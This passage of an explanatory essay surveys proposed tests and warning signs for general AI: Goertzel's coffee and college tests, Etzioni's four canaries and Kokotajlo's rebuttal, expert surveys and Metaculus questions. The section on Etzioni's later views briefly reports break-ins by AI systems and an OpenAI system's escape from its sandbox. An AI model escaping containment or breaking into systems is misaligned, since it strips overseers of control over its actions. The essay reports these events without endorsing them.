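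Other reports from the same months suggest that robots' skills are still uneven. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) treats folding a single towel as a recent achievement, and *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) argues that laundry is a better test of humanoids than athletics. Designers of later tests also preferred practical work. Gary Marcus asked for an AI that could cook competently in any kitchen, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus includes assembling a model car among its tasks.

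### A fair trial

Neither Goertzel nor the Foresight account specifies how many homes the robot must visit, how often it must succeed or how long it may take. One home is too few, because a robot that fails in three homes out of ten would still pass 70 per cent of the time. A reasonable rule would require success in at least 27 of 30 homes. That robot would then pass less than 1 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds in 95 per cent of homes would pass about 94 per cent of the time.

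Someone independent of the robot's builders would have to choose homes with a mixture of filter machines, capsule machines and stovetop pots, and keep the addresses secret until the day of the test. The robot could have general knowledge of coffee makers but no map of the house. An observer would need to watch the room and monitor the robot's network connection to check that nobody was steering it. A half-hour limit would be generous, since a person takes about ten minutes, but it would still exclude a robot that succeeds only by retrying endlessly. Spills, breakages and a cup of cold water would count as failures.

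Wozniak's 2007 sentence, taken by itself, has turned out to be wrong, since the Edinburgh robot arm can make a cup of coffee. No robot is publicly known to have passed the test that grew out of it, in either Goertzel's wording or the longer Foresight version. Robots have separately shown many of the abilities the test needs, but no single robot has publicly done the whole task in a stranger's house, from the door to the served cup. Robots may be close to passing. If one does pass soon, the extent to which that is evidence of general intelligence will depend heavily on how much coffee-making was in its training data.

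### The robot college student test

Goertzel proposed a second test in 2012, which MIRI quotes beside the first. He said he would accept that AGI existed once a robot could enrol in a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans, and get its degree". Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, still regarded graduation from elementary school or university as a fairly straightforward sign of human-level AGI, but thought partial progress much harder to measure.

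Earning a degree has some advantages over making coffee as a test of general intelligence, because it takes years, covers many subjects, and relies on work that universities already employ people to set and mark. But the exams turned out to be the easy part for machines. According to Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence*, language models could pass degree-level exams by 2024 without attending any classes. They had absorbed much of the material in training, whereas an enrolled student has to learn it during the course, from lectures, laboratory sessions and other students.

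MIRI listed the college test as probably harder than the coffee test, but the written part has proved easier, since language models were passing exams before any robot could work reliably in an unfamiliar kitchen. The full test remains open because no robot has enrolled, attended and graduated on the terms Goertzel set. An online degree would probably cause dispute. A language model could perhaps complete one without a body, and Goertzel specified a robot but did not say whether it had to attend in person.

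## Etzioni's four canaries

Goertzel's two tests would show that AGI had arrived. In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published a list of warning signs meant to appear earlier. His article in MIT Technology Review, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", called these four signs canaries and assured readers that there would still be plenty of time to prepare after one appeared. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who later worked at OpenAI, disagreed. *Response to Oren Etzioni* (Kokotajlo, 2020) reprints the whole article with his objections between the paragraphs.

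### What Etzioni ruled out

Etzioni was writing against Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, whose books treat superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. He thought the debate had become endless speculation and wanted to ask instead what evidence would warn people that such a system was close. His answer was a fundamental new capability, which he compared to a canary collapsing in a mine.

Etzioni did not count victories at Go, poker or video games as canaries. In his view, people had done most of the work by framing the problem and designing the solution, so the DeepMind team, rather than its program AlphaGo, deserved the credit for beating the human Go champions. Adapting a success to the next narrow problem took years of further work. In a talk reported by MIT Technology Review, he said that machine learning was 99 per cent human work.

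Etzioni also ruled out the full Turing test as too late to serve as a warning. He thought a pass would show that human-level AI had already arrived, and many computer scientists expected superintelligence to follow soon after. He wanted milestones between playing Go and passing the Turing test.

### Formulating learning problems

The first canary is "the automatic formulation of learning problems". Etzioni's example was a teenager who wants to depend less on their parents and decides to learn to drive. The teenager signs up for lessons, notices trouble with parallel parking, works out that the angle was wrong, and remembers the instructor's advice about the mirrors. In machine learning, people do the equivalent work. They decide what the system should learn, collect and label the examples, and write the loss function, a formula that scores the system's errors so that training can reduce them.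 The machine then finds the statistical patterns, a step Etzioni called the last mile.

Etzioni was more specific eight months later, in an interview with the philosopher John Etchemendy published by Stanford HAI as *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). The canary would be triggered if a program could formulate its own machine-learning problems, including labelling the data and writing the loss function. Etzioni thought this was probably the most interesting of the four, and Etchemendy called it the best.

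AI systems now do much of the daily work of machine-learning research. In September 2026, OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). It published figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed unaided an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

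METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined a different company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

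Neither result settles whether AI has met the first canary, which requires framing a problem and not just carrying out a task. OpenAI counted tasks that a researcher had already chosen and handed over. METR's estimate concerns "well-specified" tasks, for which somebody has already defined success. The invented example of a company that wants a better customer-service chatbot shows how much a person can leave to the machine.

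| What a person supplies | What the machine has to work out |
|---|---|
| Labelled complaints, a loss function and a target score | How to run the training and fix what breaks |
| The goal of spotting angry customers sooner | Which data to collect, how to label them and what to count as an error |
| The general subject of customer complaints | Which question is worth asking, as well as everything in the row above |
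| Nothing | That there is something here worth learning at all |

OpenAI's figures mostly cover the kind of work in the first row. Etzioni's canary begins at the second row, because his 2020 description includes the labels and the loss function. The teenager he mentions belongs in the last row.

At least one published system has worked at the level of the third row. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposes hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and writes up the results. The team gave it a broad topic and, with the organisers' consent, submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One scored well enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. For that paper, the program added its own term to a loss function to try to make neural networks better at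 combining familiar parts in new ways, and tested the idea on artificial arithmetic problems. The paper reported that the idea did not work.

That comes very close to what Etzioni described to Etchemendy. But a workshop is easier to get into than the main conference, and people had supplied the topic and picked the three best papers from a larger batch. A sceptic can fairly say that humans were still deciding what was worth learning. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between the "automated research intern" it says it has achieved and the automated AI researcher it is aiming for by March 2028. One of the main differences is that a researcher chooses the problem.

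The first canary is therefore disputed. A program has formulated a learning problem within a subject chosen by people, but no public result shows one doing so from a motive of its own. Etzioni might never accept that the stricter reading, which requires such a motive, has been met. At a 2023 forum, according to Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023), he said he did not believe that AI becomes a being with its own will and initiative. If the canary requires a will, no amount of research skill would trigger it. Kokotajlo accepted this canary as a good sign that AGI was near and guessed in 2020 that it would probably last another ten years, but on the looser reading it lasted about five.

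### Human-level driving

Etzioni's second canary is the self-driving car. He wrote that society should deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduce accident rates, but that the canary would keel over "only when human-level driving is achieved". His example of what remained hard was a person in a wheelchair crossing the street, the kind of unusual event in which an AI system can fail catastrophically.

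Driverless taxis arrived sooner than Etzioni had expected. In an earlier Xconomy interview, *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*, he predicted that by 2035 computers would be driving people's cars "at least sometimes". By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Baidu was running a similar service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

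The best crash figures come from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared the company's driverless cars in four cities with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The gap in injuries is far too large to be due to chance, but 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to say much about deaths alone. The American average is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving over the same distance would produce fewer than one.

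These results easily meet the standard Etzioni set for deployment. In the Stanford interview he called it a moral imperative to roll out any technology that reduces the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads. The results are weaker evidence of human-level driving, because Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has chosen and mapped in detail, whereas a competent human driver can rent a car in an unfamiliar place and drive down an unmapped farm track in the rain.

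The cars also tend to fail in situations that people find fairly easy. When a power cut shut off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its software could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm, and the blackout caused a surge in these requests. That month, Waymo also recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had recorded about 20 cases. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and some drive drunk, so these incidents don't show that the cars are worse drivers overall. They show that a car can need help with a broken traffic light even if it is much safer than a person on average.

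The second canary is also disputed, because "human-level" can be read in two ways. Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate, but they cannot drive wherever and whenever a licensed adult can. Etzioni distinguished human-level driving from mere accident reduction, which favours the broader reading, but he never said how much of the road network a car would have to cover.

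### AI doctors

Etzioni wrote that by 2020 AI could analyse medical images with superhuman accuracy, but that this was only a small part of a doctor's job. An AI doctor would also have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. It would have to approximate doctors' abilities "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances", though it would not have to pass for a human. Kokotajlo agreed that such an AI doctor would be a strong sign, since medicine requires many different skills and the ability to combine them.

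Interviewing patients is the part that researchers have tested most directly. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of AMIE, a Google language model trained for medical conversation. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text message, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialist doctors who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including several measures of empathy.

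The format favoured the machine, because few doctors are used to diagnosing strangers in a chat window, where they cannot see or physically examine the patient. The patients were actors who had studied their symptoms beforehand, whereas real patients leave things out.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than a control group using whatever they normally would. Participants often gave the models incomplete information or failed to pick out the right suggestion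 from the reply. A good doctor would have asked for the missing details. The models date from 2024 and are well behind today's, and unlike AMIE they had no special training in taking a medical history. Still, unlike an exam question, the experiment tests whether a system gets the facts out of a person who doesn't know which ones matter.

Utah has gone further than experiments and let AI systems prescribe. It first allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Then, on 5 October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), describes how oversight loosens in stages:

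| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

This is a sensible way to introduce an untried prescriber, but 500 cases are too few to learn much about rare mistakes. Even if the physicians found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about one in 170, by the usual 95 per cent standard. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so the worst outcomes are mild.

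The same restriction keeps the pilot from satisfying Etzioni's item. He asked for breadth and the ability to cope with surprises, and Utah's regulators designed the pilot to need as little of either as possible. AMIE is much broader, but a text consultation is only one part of a doctor's work. No public result shows a system handling the full range, including examinations, complications and work with colleagues, so the third canary remains open. The best models of late 2026 may be able to do most of the intellectual part of the job but be held back by caution and law. If so, the canary will die only some time after the ability exists, making it a late warning.

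### A conversation with Alexa

For his last canary, Etzioni chose limited versions of the Turing test. He had told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, "My trophy doesn't fit into my carry-on because it is too large", and asked what he should do. Alexa replied that it didn't know that one. He concluded that it could not tell whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag, and added that a machine so easily confused was hardly poised to take over the world. The canary would fall if Alexa could hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic", which demands more than answering the trophy question.

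Etzioni adapted his question from the Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. Usually, the tester asks what "it" refers to, then changes "large" to "small" and asks again, which should reverse the answer. Etzioni asked for advice instead, which makes the question easier to pass by accident. Checking the trophy in as hold luggage would be good advice even if the machine had taken "it" to mean the bag. Only a bad answer, such as recommending a smaller bag, would reveal the mistake.

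This canary has been met. Any of the leading chatbots can answer the trophy question, explain the pronoun, and then discuss the history of sporting trophies at length. Alexa, which the canary mentions, is no longer an exception, since Amazon rebuilt it around large language models in 2025. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that daily life changed little when the popular version of the Turing test "went whooshing by", even though computers could now converse.

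The date is harder to establish than the verdict. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that first drew wide attention to language models, appeared within months of Etzioni's article. In the Stanford interview that October, Etzioni said GPT-3 could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old, and that none of the canaries had fallen. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By the end of 2023, Etzioni told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the biggest surprise had been the arrival of general tools "which you can talk to about anything". This closely matches his own fourth canary, though he did not mention it. He also said that AI "used to be narrow" and that each new application had once required starting from scratch. In 2020 he had called AI systems idiots savants, each built separately by hand, and had thought the versatility of a five-year-old was decades away.

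Etzioni asked for a dialogue, which other people can read and judge, so his item doesn't depend on whether a language model understands what it writes, which some people would still deny. He told Etchemendy about a harder test. If asked to run a true Turing test, he would begin with the SAT, the American university entrance exam, including its essay questions, and leave small talk about films and weather until afterwards. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 710 and 700 out of 800 on the exam's two main sections. By then the exam's owner had dropped the essay for most candidates. Etzioni also wanted the machine to make the same mistakes that humans make, an odd requirement that Turing's game shares.

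### "Ample time"

If a canary collapsed, Etzioni wrote, "we will have ample time before the emergence of human-level AI" to design reliable off-switches and decide which red lines AI should not cross. Until then, he argued, worrying about superintelligence would distract from existing problems such as AI's effect on jobs and its use in criminal sentencing. Andrew Ng, who later proposed the Turing-AGI Test, had compared fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni quoted him and wrote that, until the canaries started dying, Ng was "entirely correct".

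Kokotajlo's main objection was that these claims conflict. Etzioni had set out to find signs that superintelligence was "around the corner", and such a sign cannot also mean that there is a long wait ahead. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the canaries. He agreed that once a machine could do a doctor's job, human-level AI would not be far off, but for each canary he asked whether people shouldn't start preparing before that point. To the conversation with Alexa, which turned out to be the first of the four to fall, he replied only "Yep. Same response."

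The charge of contradiction is a little too strong. In the Stanford interview, Etzioni said a dead canary would mean that AI was "a lot closer than we thought", and that if none died, it might be decades or even centuries away. Someone whose estimate fell from a century to 20 years could consistently say that AGI was much closer and that there was ample time. But Etzioni never said how many years of warning a dead canary would give or how many years preparation would take, and his claim that there would be ample time depends on both.

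Waiting for a sign of AGI is safe only if the sign comes early enough for people to agree that it has appeared and then prepare. If a canary dies ten years before AGI, but people argue for four years over whether it is dead and then need eight years to prepare, they will be two years late. Such disagreement matters in practice, since people now dispute whether two of Etzioni's four canaries have died. Kokotajlo thought preparation might take several years, perhaps many. He also thought Etzioni was naive to suppose that off-switches and red lines would be enough, given the large literature on why such measures can fail.

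Etzioni's other defence was that planning for very unlikely disasters is a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. Such an argument can justify almost anything, including its opposite, since one can equally imagine a god who punishes believers. Kokotajlo replied that the chance of AGI arriving soon was nowhere near that small. He thought it was much higher than the chance of having a car accident today or of one's house burning down, risks for which sensible people wear seat belts and buy insurance. He added, in early 2020, that by Etzioni's reasoning a government should give its disease-control agency no money for pandemics until a local epidemic has begun to spread.

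Kokotajlo had the stronger argument. His case for early preparation holds even if AGI is far off, as long as preparing takes a long time and the warning might be short. One commenter on his post added that some decisions cannot wait for a warning. If some routes to AGI are safer than others, researchers need to know which ones well before they commit to one.

The first canary, a machine that can frame and solve problems in machine learning, could help to build its successor, so its arrival would shorten the "ample time" people were supposed to have to prepare. A self-driving car or an AI doctor does little to bring AGI closer. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and may create a runaway loop. Others expect a much longer wait, but even inside the industry, few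 people talk as though there is plenty of time. Kahn reports that when OpenAI published its account of faster research in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Etzioni wrote that Ng was right until the canaries started dying. One has since died, so by Etzioni's own standard there is no longer an excuse for waiting.

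### Etzioni's later views

Etzioni still rejects the idea of AI as a rival species. In early 2026 he told GeekWire that AI agents were "power tools, but still tools working on our behalf". He complained that an agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one, and said that "artificial reliability" was still some way off. In 2020 he had thought AI systems too narrow to be worth fearing, whereas he now finds them broad but erratic.

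He has also become more concerned about control. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed a series of break-ins by AI systems. In his GeekWire column, *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni called them entirely predictable. He argued that better alignment, meaning training a system to want what its makers want, would not prevent the next one, and that companies should limit what an agent can access. His column of 11 October (Etzioni, 2026) describes a video debate with Max Tegmark, one of the two authors he had criticised in 2020. He reports that they disagreed over whether an OpenAI system's escape from its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, was a case of rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should have only the access they need.

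Limits on access closely resemble the off-switches and red lines that Etzioni expected people to design once a canary had collapsed. He was still arguing for such measures almost four years after ChatGPT's release, when the break-ins had already begun.

Etzioni discussed the canaries with Etchemendy in October 2020 but does not appear to have published a follow-up since. His University of Washington page lists the original article but no sequel among his selected works, which run to 2022. He had called the list "illustrative rather than comprehensive", so he may never have meant to track whether its conditions were met. His silence alone doesn't mean the four conditions have lapsed, because he has not withdrawn them and anyone can still check them against events.

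## Milestones drawn from surveys of experts

Etzioni chose his four canaries himself, but others have drawn on larger groups. Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge developed a way to derive canaries from interviews. AI Impacts, a Californian research group, has asked thousands of AI researchers when machines will reach particular milestones.

### Turning interviews into canaries

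Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, begin with a future event, ask experts what stands in its way, and then work out which obstacles are most worth watching. Their main example is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks.

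The milestones are based on 25 interviews with experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, taken from an earlier study by Cremer. The experts named the main limitations that kept the machine learning of the day from reaching HLMI. Cremer and Whittlestone prefer this to asking for milestones directly, because researchers know the faults of the methods they use every day much better than they know the route to HLMI. Each limitation is restated as the missing ability, so a complaint that systems cannot keep learning after training becomes the milestone "continual learning". The list has 34 entries, from grammar and common sense to conscious perception.

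The next step is a causal graph, in which arrows connect the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow further progress on B. Ideally, a mixed group of experts would draw the graph, debate the arrows and vote where they could not agree. Cremer and Whittlestone drew their illustrative graph without such a group and call it "far from definitive".

A milestone counts as a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck, the only route to something important. Once a system has such an ability, several others become achievable, so progress may suddenly speed up. Cremer and Whittlestone think this has happened before, when training methods for many-layered neural networks led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

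Their map produced three candidates:

- representations that separate a scene or sentence into parts which the system can label and recombine
- flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and retrieve it for use in new tasks
- positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention

One path on the map runs from representation through flexible memory to continual learning. Suppose an AI assistant handles a firm's deliveries. It needs representation to reduce a long phone call to the fact that a customer has moved to York, because it could not store and search every call in full. It needs flexible memory to replace the old address with the new one and find it again later. It needs both for continual learning, which means keeping its knowledge up to date for years without retraining. Flexible memory also has arrows to four other abilities,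 including reinterpretation, which would let the assistant realise that last month's returned parcels had gone to the wrong house.

### The three canaries today

Leading models have met the milestone of positing unobservables, which means inferring things that can't be directly observed. Given a photograph of a man patting his pockets beside a locked front door, any leading model can infer that he has lost his keys, although the picture shows neither the keys nor his intention.

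Whether AI has flexible memory is disputed. AI agents now keep, search and correct notes. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, reports that Anthropic's Fable finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play, which would be hard without some record of earlier events. But much of this memory is text kept outside the neural network, which does not change as the agent works. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning, which shows how much can depend on such outside help.

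Representation is also disputed, and it is the hardest to judge because it concerns what happens inside a system. Researchers can find internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts, but single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Systems can now clearly handle grammar and mathematical reasoning, two of the abilities that were supposed to depend on this canary, so anyone who had waited for researchers to confirm it would have received the warning after those abilities had appeared.

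The arrows between milestones were probably less informative than they looked. Training larger models on more data improved many of the 34 abilities at about the same time, and when one cause improves most of the abilities, it matters less which milestone leads to which. Cremer and Whittlestone foresaw part of the difficulty. They wrote that some canaries might leave very little time to prepare, and recommended a low threshold for calling something a canary, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. Their method, which depends on many experts debating the map, has not had a full test.

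### The AI Impacts surveys

Cremer and Whittlestone complained that surveys asking experts to predict dates cannot explain why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. The best-known of these surveys were led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which was sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015; 21 per cent replied. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals, and 15 per cent replied.

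| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do all tasks | Even chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The researchers also estimated dates for narrower milestones, 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. A milestone counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. This wording keeps commercial decisions out of the forecast but makes it harder to check, because a laboratory might never try something it could do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which respondents instead predicted when each milestone would be "achieved and made public".

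In the 2023 survey, each respondent estimated dates for only four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. Each estimate consisted of three points, such as the years by which the chance that AI could do the task would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50 per cent as the combined forecast.

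In the 14 months between the second and third surveys, during which ChatGPT appeared, the forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier. The average shift across all 32 was one year earlier. More surprisingly, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of the paper that forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later. The three that moved earlier were the Putnam competition, publishable theorems and the best-selling novel, which the 2016 respondents had expected to take longest.

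### Tasks or occupations

The last two columns of the table describe almost the same achievement. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second should follow at once from the first, but the dates were about 70 years apart in 2023 and more than 60 in every round.

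Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others, one of which asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first probably leads people to give a later date. Nilsson's employment test has a similar weakness, because its score depends on whether one counts jobs or tasks. The difference there is real, while in the surveys it seems to come mostly from how people think about the question.

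Smaller changes to the question also shifted the forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked to give a year for each probability put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Forecasts also varied by where respondents had studied. In 2016, the forecast was 30 years for those who took their first degree in Asia and 74 for those who took it in North America. These differences are too large for a government to learn from these surveys how long it has to prepare.

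### Ten tasks from the surveys

The narrower tasks are more useful because many can now be checked. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50 per cent.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates | 2050 | By 2033 | Met |
| "Routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of the theorems too | 2059 | 2045 | Disputed |
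| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | Not asked | 2035 | Disputed |
| Explain a machine's moves in any game it plays well, so that a layman finds the explanation concise and complete | 2026 | By 2033 | Disputed |
| Compose and record a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | By 2033 | Disputed |
| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | By 2033 | Open |
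| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 2022 | By 2033 | Open |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | 2024 | By 2033 | Open |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2028 | By 2033 | Met |
| Do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply | 2031 | Later than 2031 | Open |

The 2016 forecast for the Putnam mathematics competition was about 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The next month a program from the start-up Axiom Math solved all 12 problems on the 2025 exam, although it took longer than the six hours that students get.

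It is harder to judge whether AI has met the milestone for new theorems. The blog Planned Obsolescence counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled by August 2026, with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked. Mathematicians would surely have published many of these results. The survey doesn't require the machine to write the paper, which critics of the blog's own forecast thought AI could not do. But it does require the machine to come up with the theorem, and in these cases people had already posed the question.

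Replicating a paper is far easier for AI agents when they can use the original code. In April 2025 OpenAI asked agents to rebuild the results of 20 conference papers without it, and the best achieved an average score of 21 per cent. In December 2025 Princeton researchers declared CORE-Bench, their benchmark for replication with the original code, solved. The survey question cites the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, an annual exercise in which researchers re-examine published work, but nobody appears to have had an agent's replication judged there.

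Any chatbot can now produce a fluent explanation of a chess move. Under the survey wording, the explanation only has to *feel* complete to a layman, so a plausible invention would pass. A true explanation is much harder, and in 2023 only 20 per cent of respondents gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's real reasons for a choice. The wording also covers "any computer game", but no one has tested such explanations across all the games that machines play well.

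The song milestone is hard to judge because a song can be "good enough" for the Top 40 and never get there for lack of promotion. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country music downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough to lead that chart, so topping it is far easier than entering the main Hot 100. The novel milestone has a similar problem, because a famous name sells books. Even so, no novel known to be written by a machine seems to have made the *New York Times* list, and Planned Obsolescence still described the writing of AI agents as poor in August 2026.

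Robots have done best at running. In April 2026 a humanoid from the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, well under the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, a distance no person has run in under 12 and a half. Nobody has staged the 5 km race itself, but the survey's definition of "feasible" doesn't require one.

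Progress on manual tasks has been much slower. Robots can fold clothes, but household robots are still slow and inconsistent, and no company appears to have timed one against shop staff. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had robot arms build small brick models designed by an AI program, but these were far simpler than any set sold in shops. Retail salespeople must deal with customers as well as do physical work. When Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop in 2025, Claude didn't have to do physical work such as stocking shelves or fitting shoes, but it still sold some goods below cost and was easily talked into discounts.

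### Experts as milestone-setters

By the end of 2026, some of the 2016 forecasts had proved too late and others too early, which an average over all the tasks would hide. Machines had mastered the Putnam decades earlier than forecast, but folding laundry and assembling LEGO, two of the tasks that experts thought closest, were overdue.

In an early attempt to score the forecasts, Levermore (2023), writing for Rethink Priorities, judged that the experts had expected nine of the milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a forecast of 70 per cent for something that happens scores 0.09. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The experts were therefore about right on how many milestones machines would reach, but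 only a little better than the 50 per cent forecaster at predicting which ones. However, Levermore counted only public achievements, which is a stricter standard than feasibility.

Researchers also seem to overrate the difficulty of their own work. In 2016, researchers educated in North America expected machines to take over retail sales in about 20 years and AI research in about 124. In 2023, respondents asked to name one of the last occupations to be automated most often chose computing and mathematical jobs. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by 2028. It may well miss that target, but few people in the field would still expect AI research to be automated a century later than retail sales.

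A more recent set of forecasts proved too cautious overall. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, two each in game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. By mid-August, AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics, a little ahead in game play and game design, and roughly on track in logistics and video. The author estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted, although several people had warned in January that the predictions probably overestimated progress. The estimate is rough because the author scored their own forecasts, with a lot of help from AI models.

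Progress was uneven even within those ten predictions, and the experts surveyed in 2016 gave too early a date for laundry. Moving every forecast date earlier to correct for past caution would therefore be a mistake.

The choice of milestones also introduces bias, because experts who write milestones that anyone can judge will tend to pick the kind of work that AI masters first. Planned Obsolescence gave AI an 80 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and a 20 per cent chance of organising a typical wedding for 100 guests. By August, several systems had perfect scores at the Olympiad, but AI was still far from being able to organise the wedding. Planned Obsolescence notes that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. An Olympiad problem comes with a complete statement and a marking scheme,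 whereas a wedding planner has to find out what the couple want and deal with a caterer who cancels.

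## The two Metaculus questions on general AI

AI Impacts surveys researchers every few years, while Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets anyone predict when something will happen and change the prediction as news arrives. Two questions that opened there in 2020, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and one on the first "general" system, have become standard references in arguments about how soon AGI will come. Each requires a single system to perform four feats. Most of the feats have numerical thresholds, and each question includes a procedure for settling disputes, so the questions are easier to check than Etzioni's canaries.

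On 26 October 2026, both questions were still open on Metaculus, with median forecasts of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI.

### Four criteria for weakly general AI

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put the weaker question to forecasters on 18 January 2020. The username belongs to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) preserves the wording as it stood in 2023, when the system had to do four things that a typical college-educated person would find easy:

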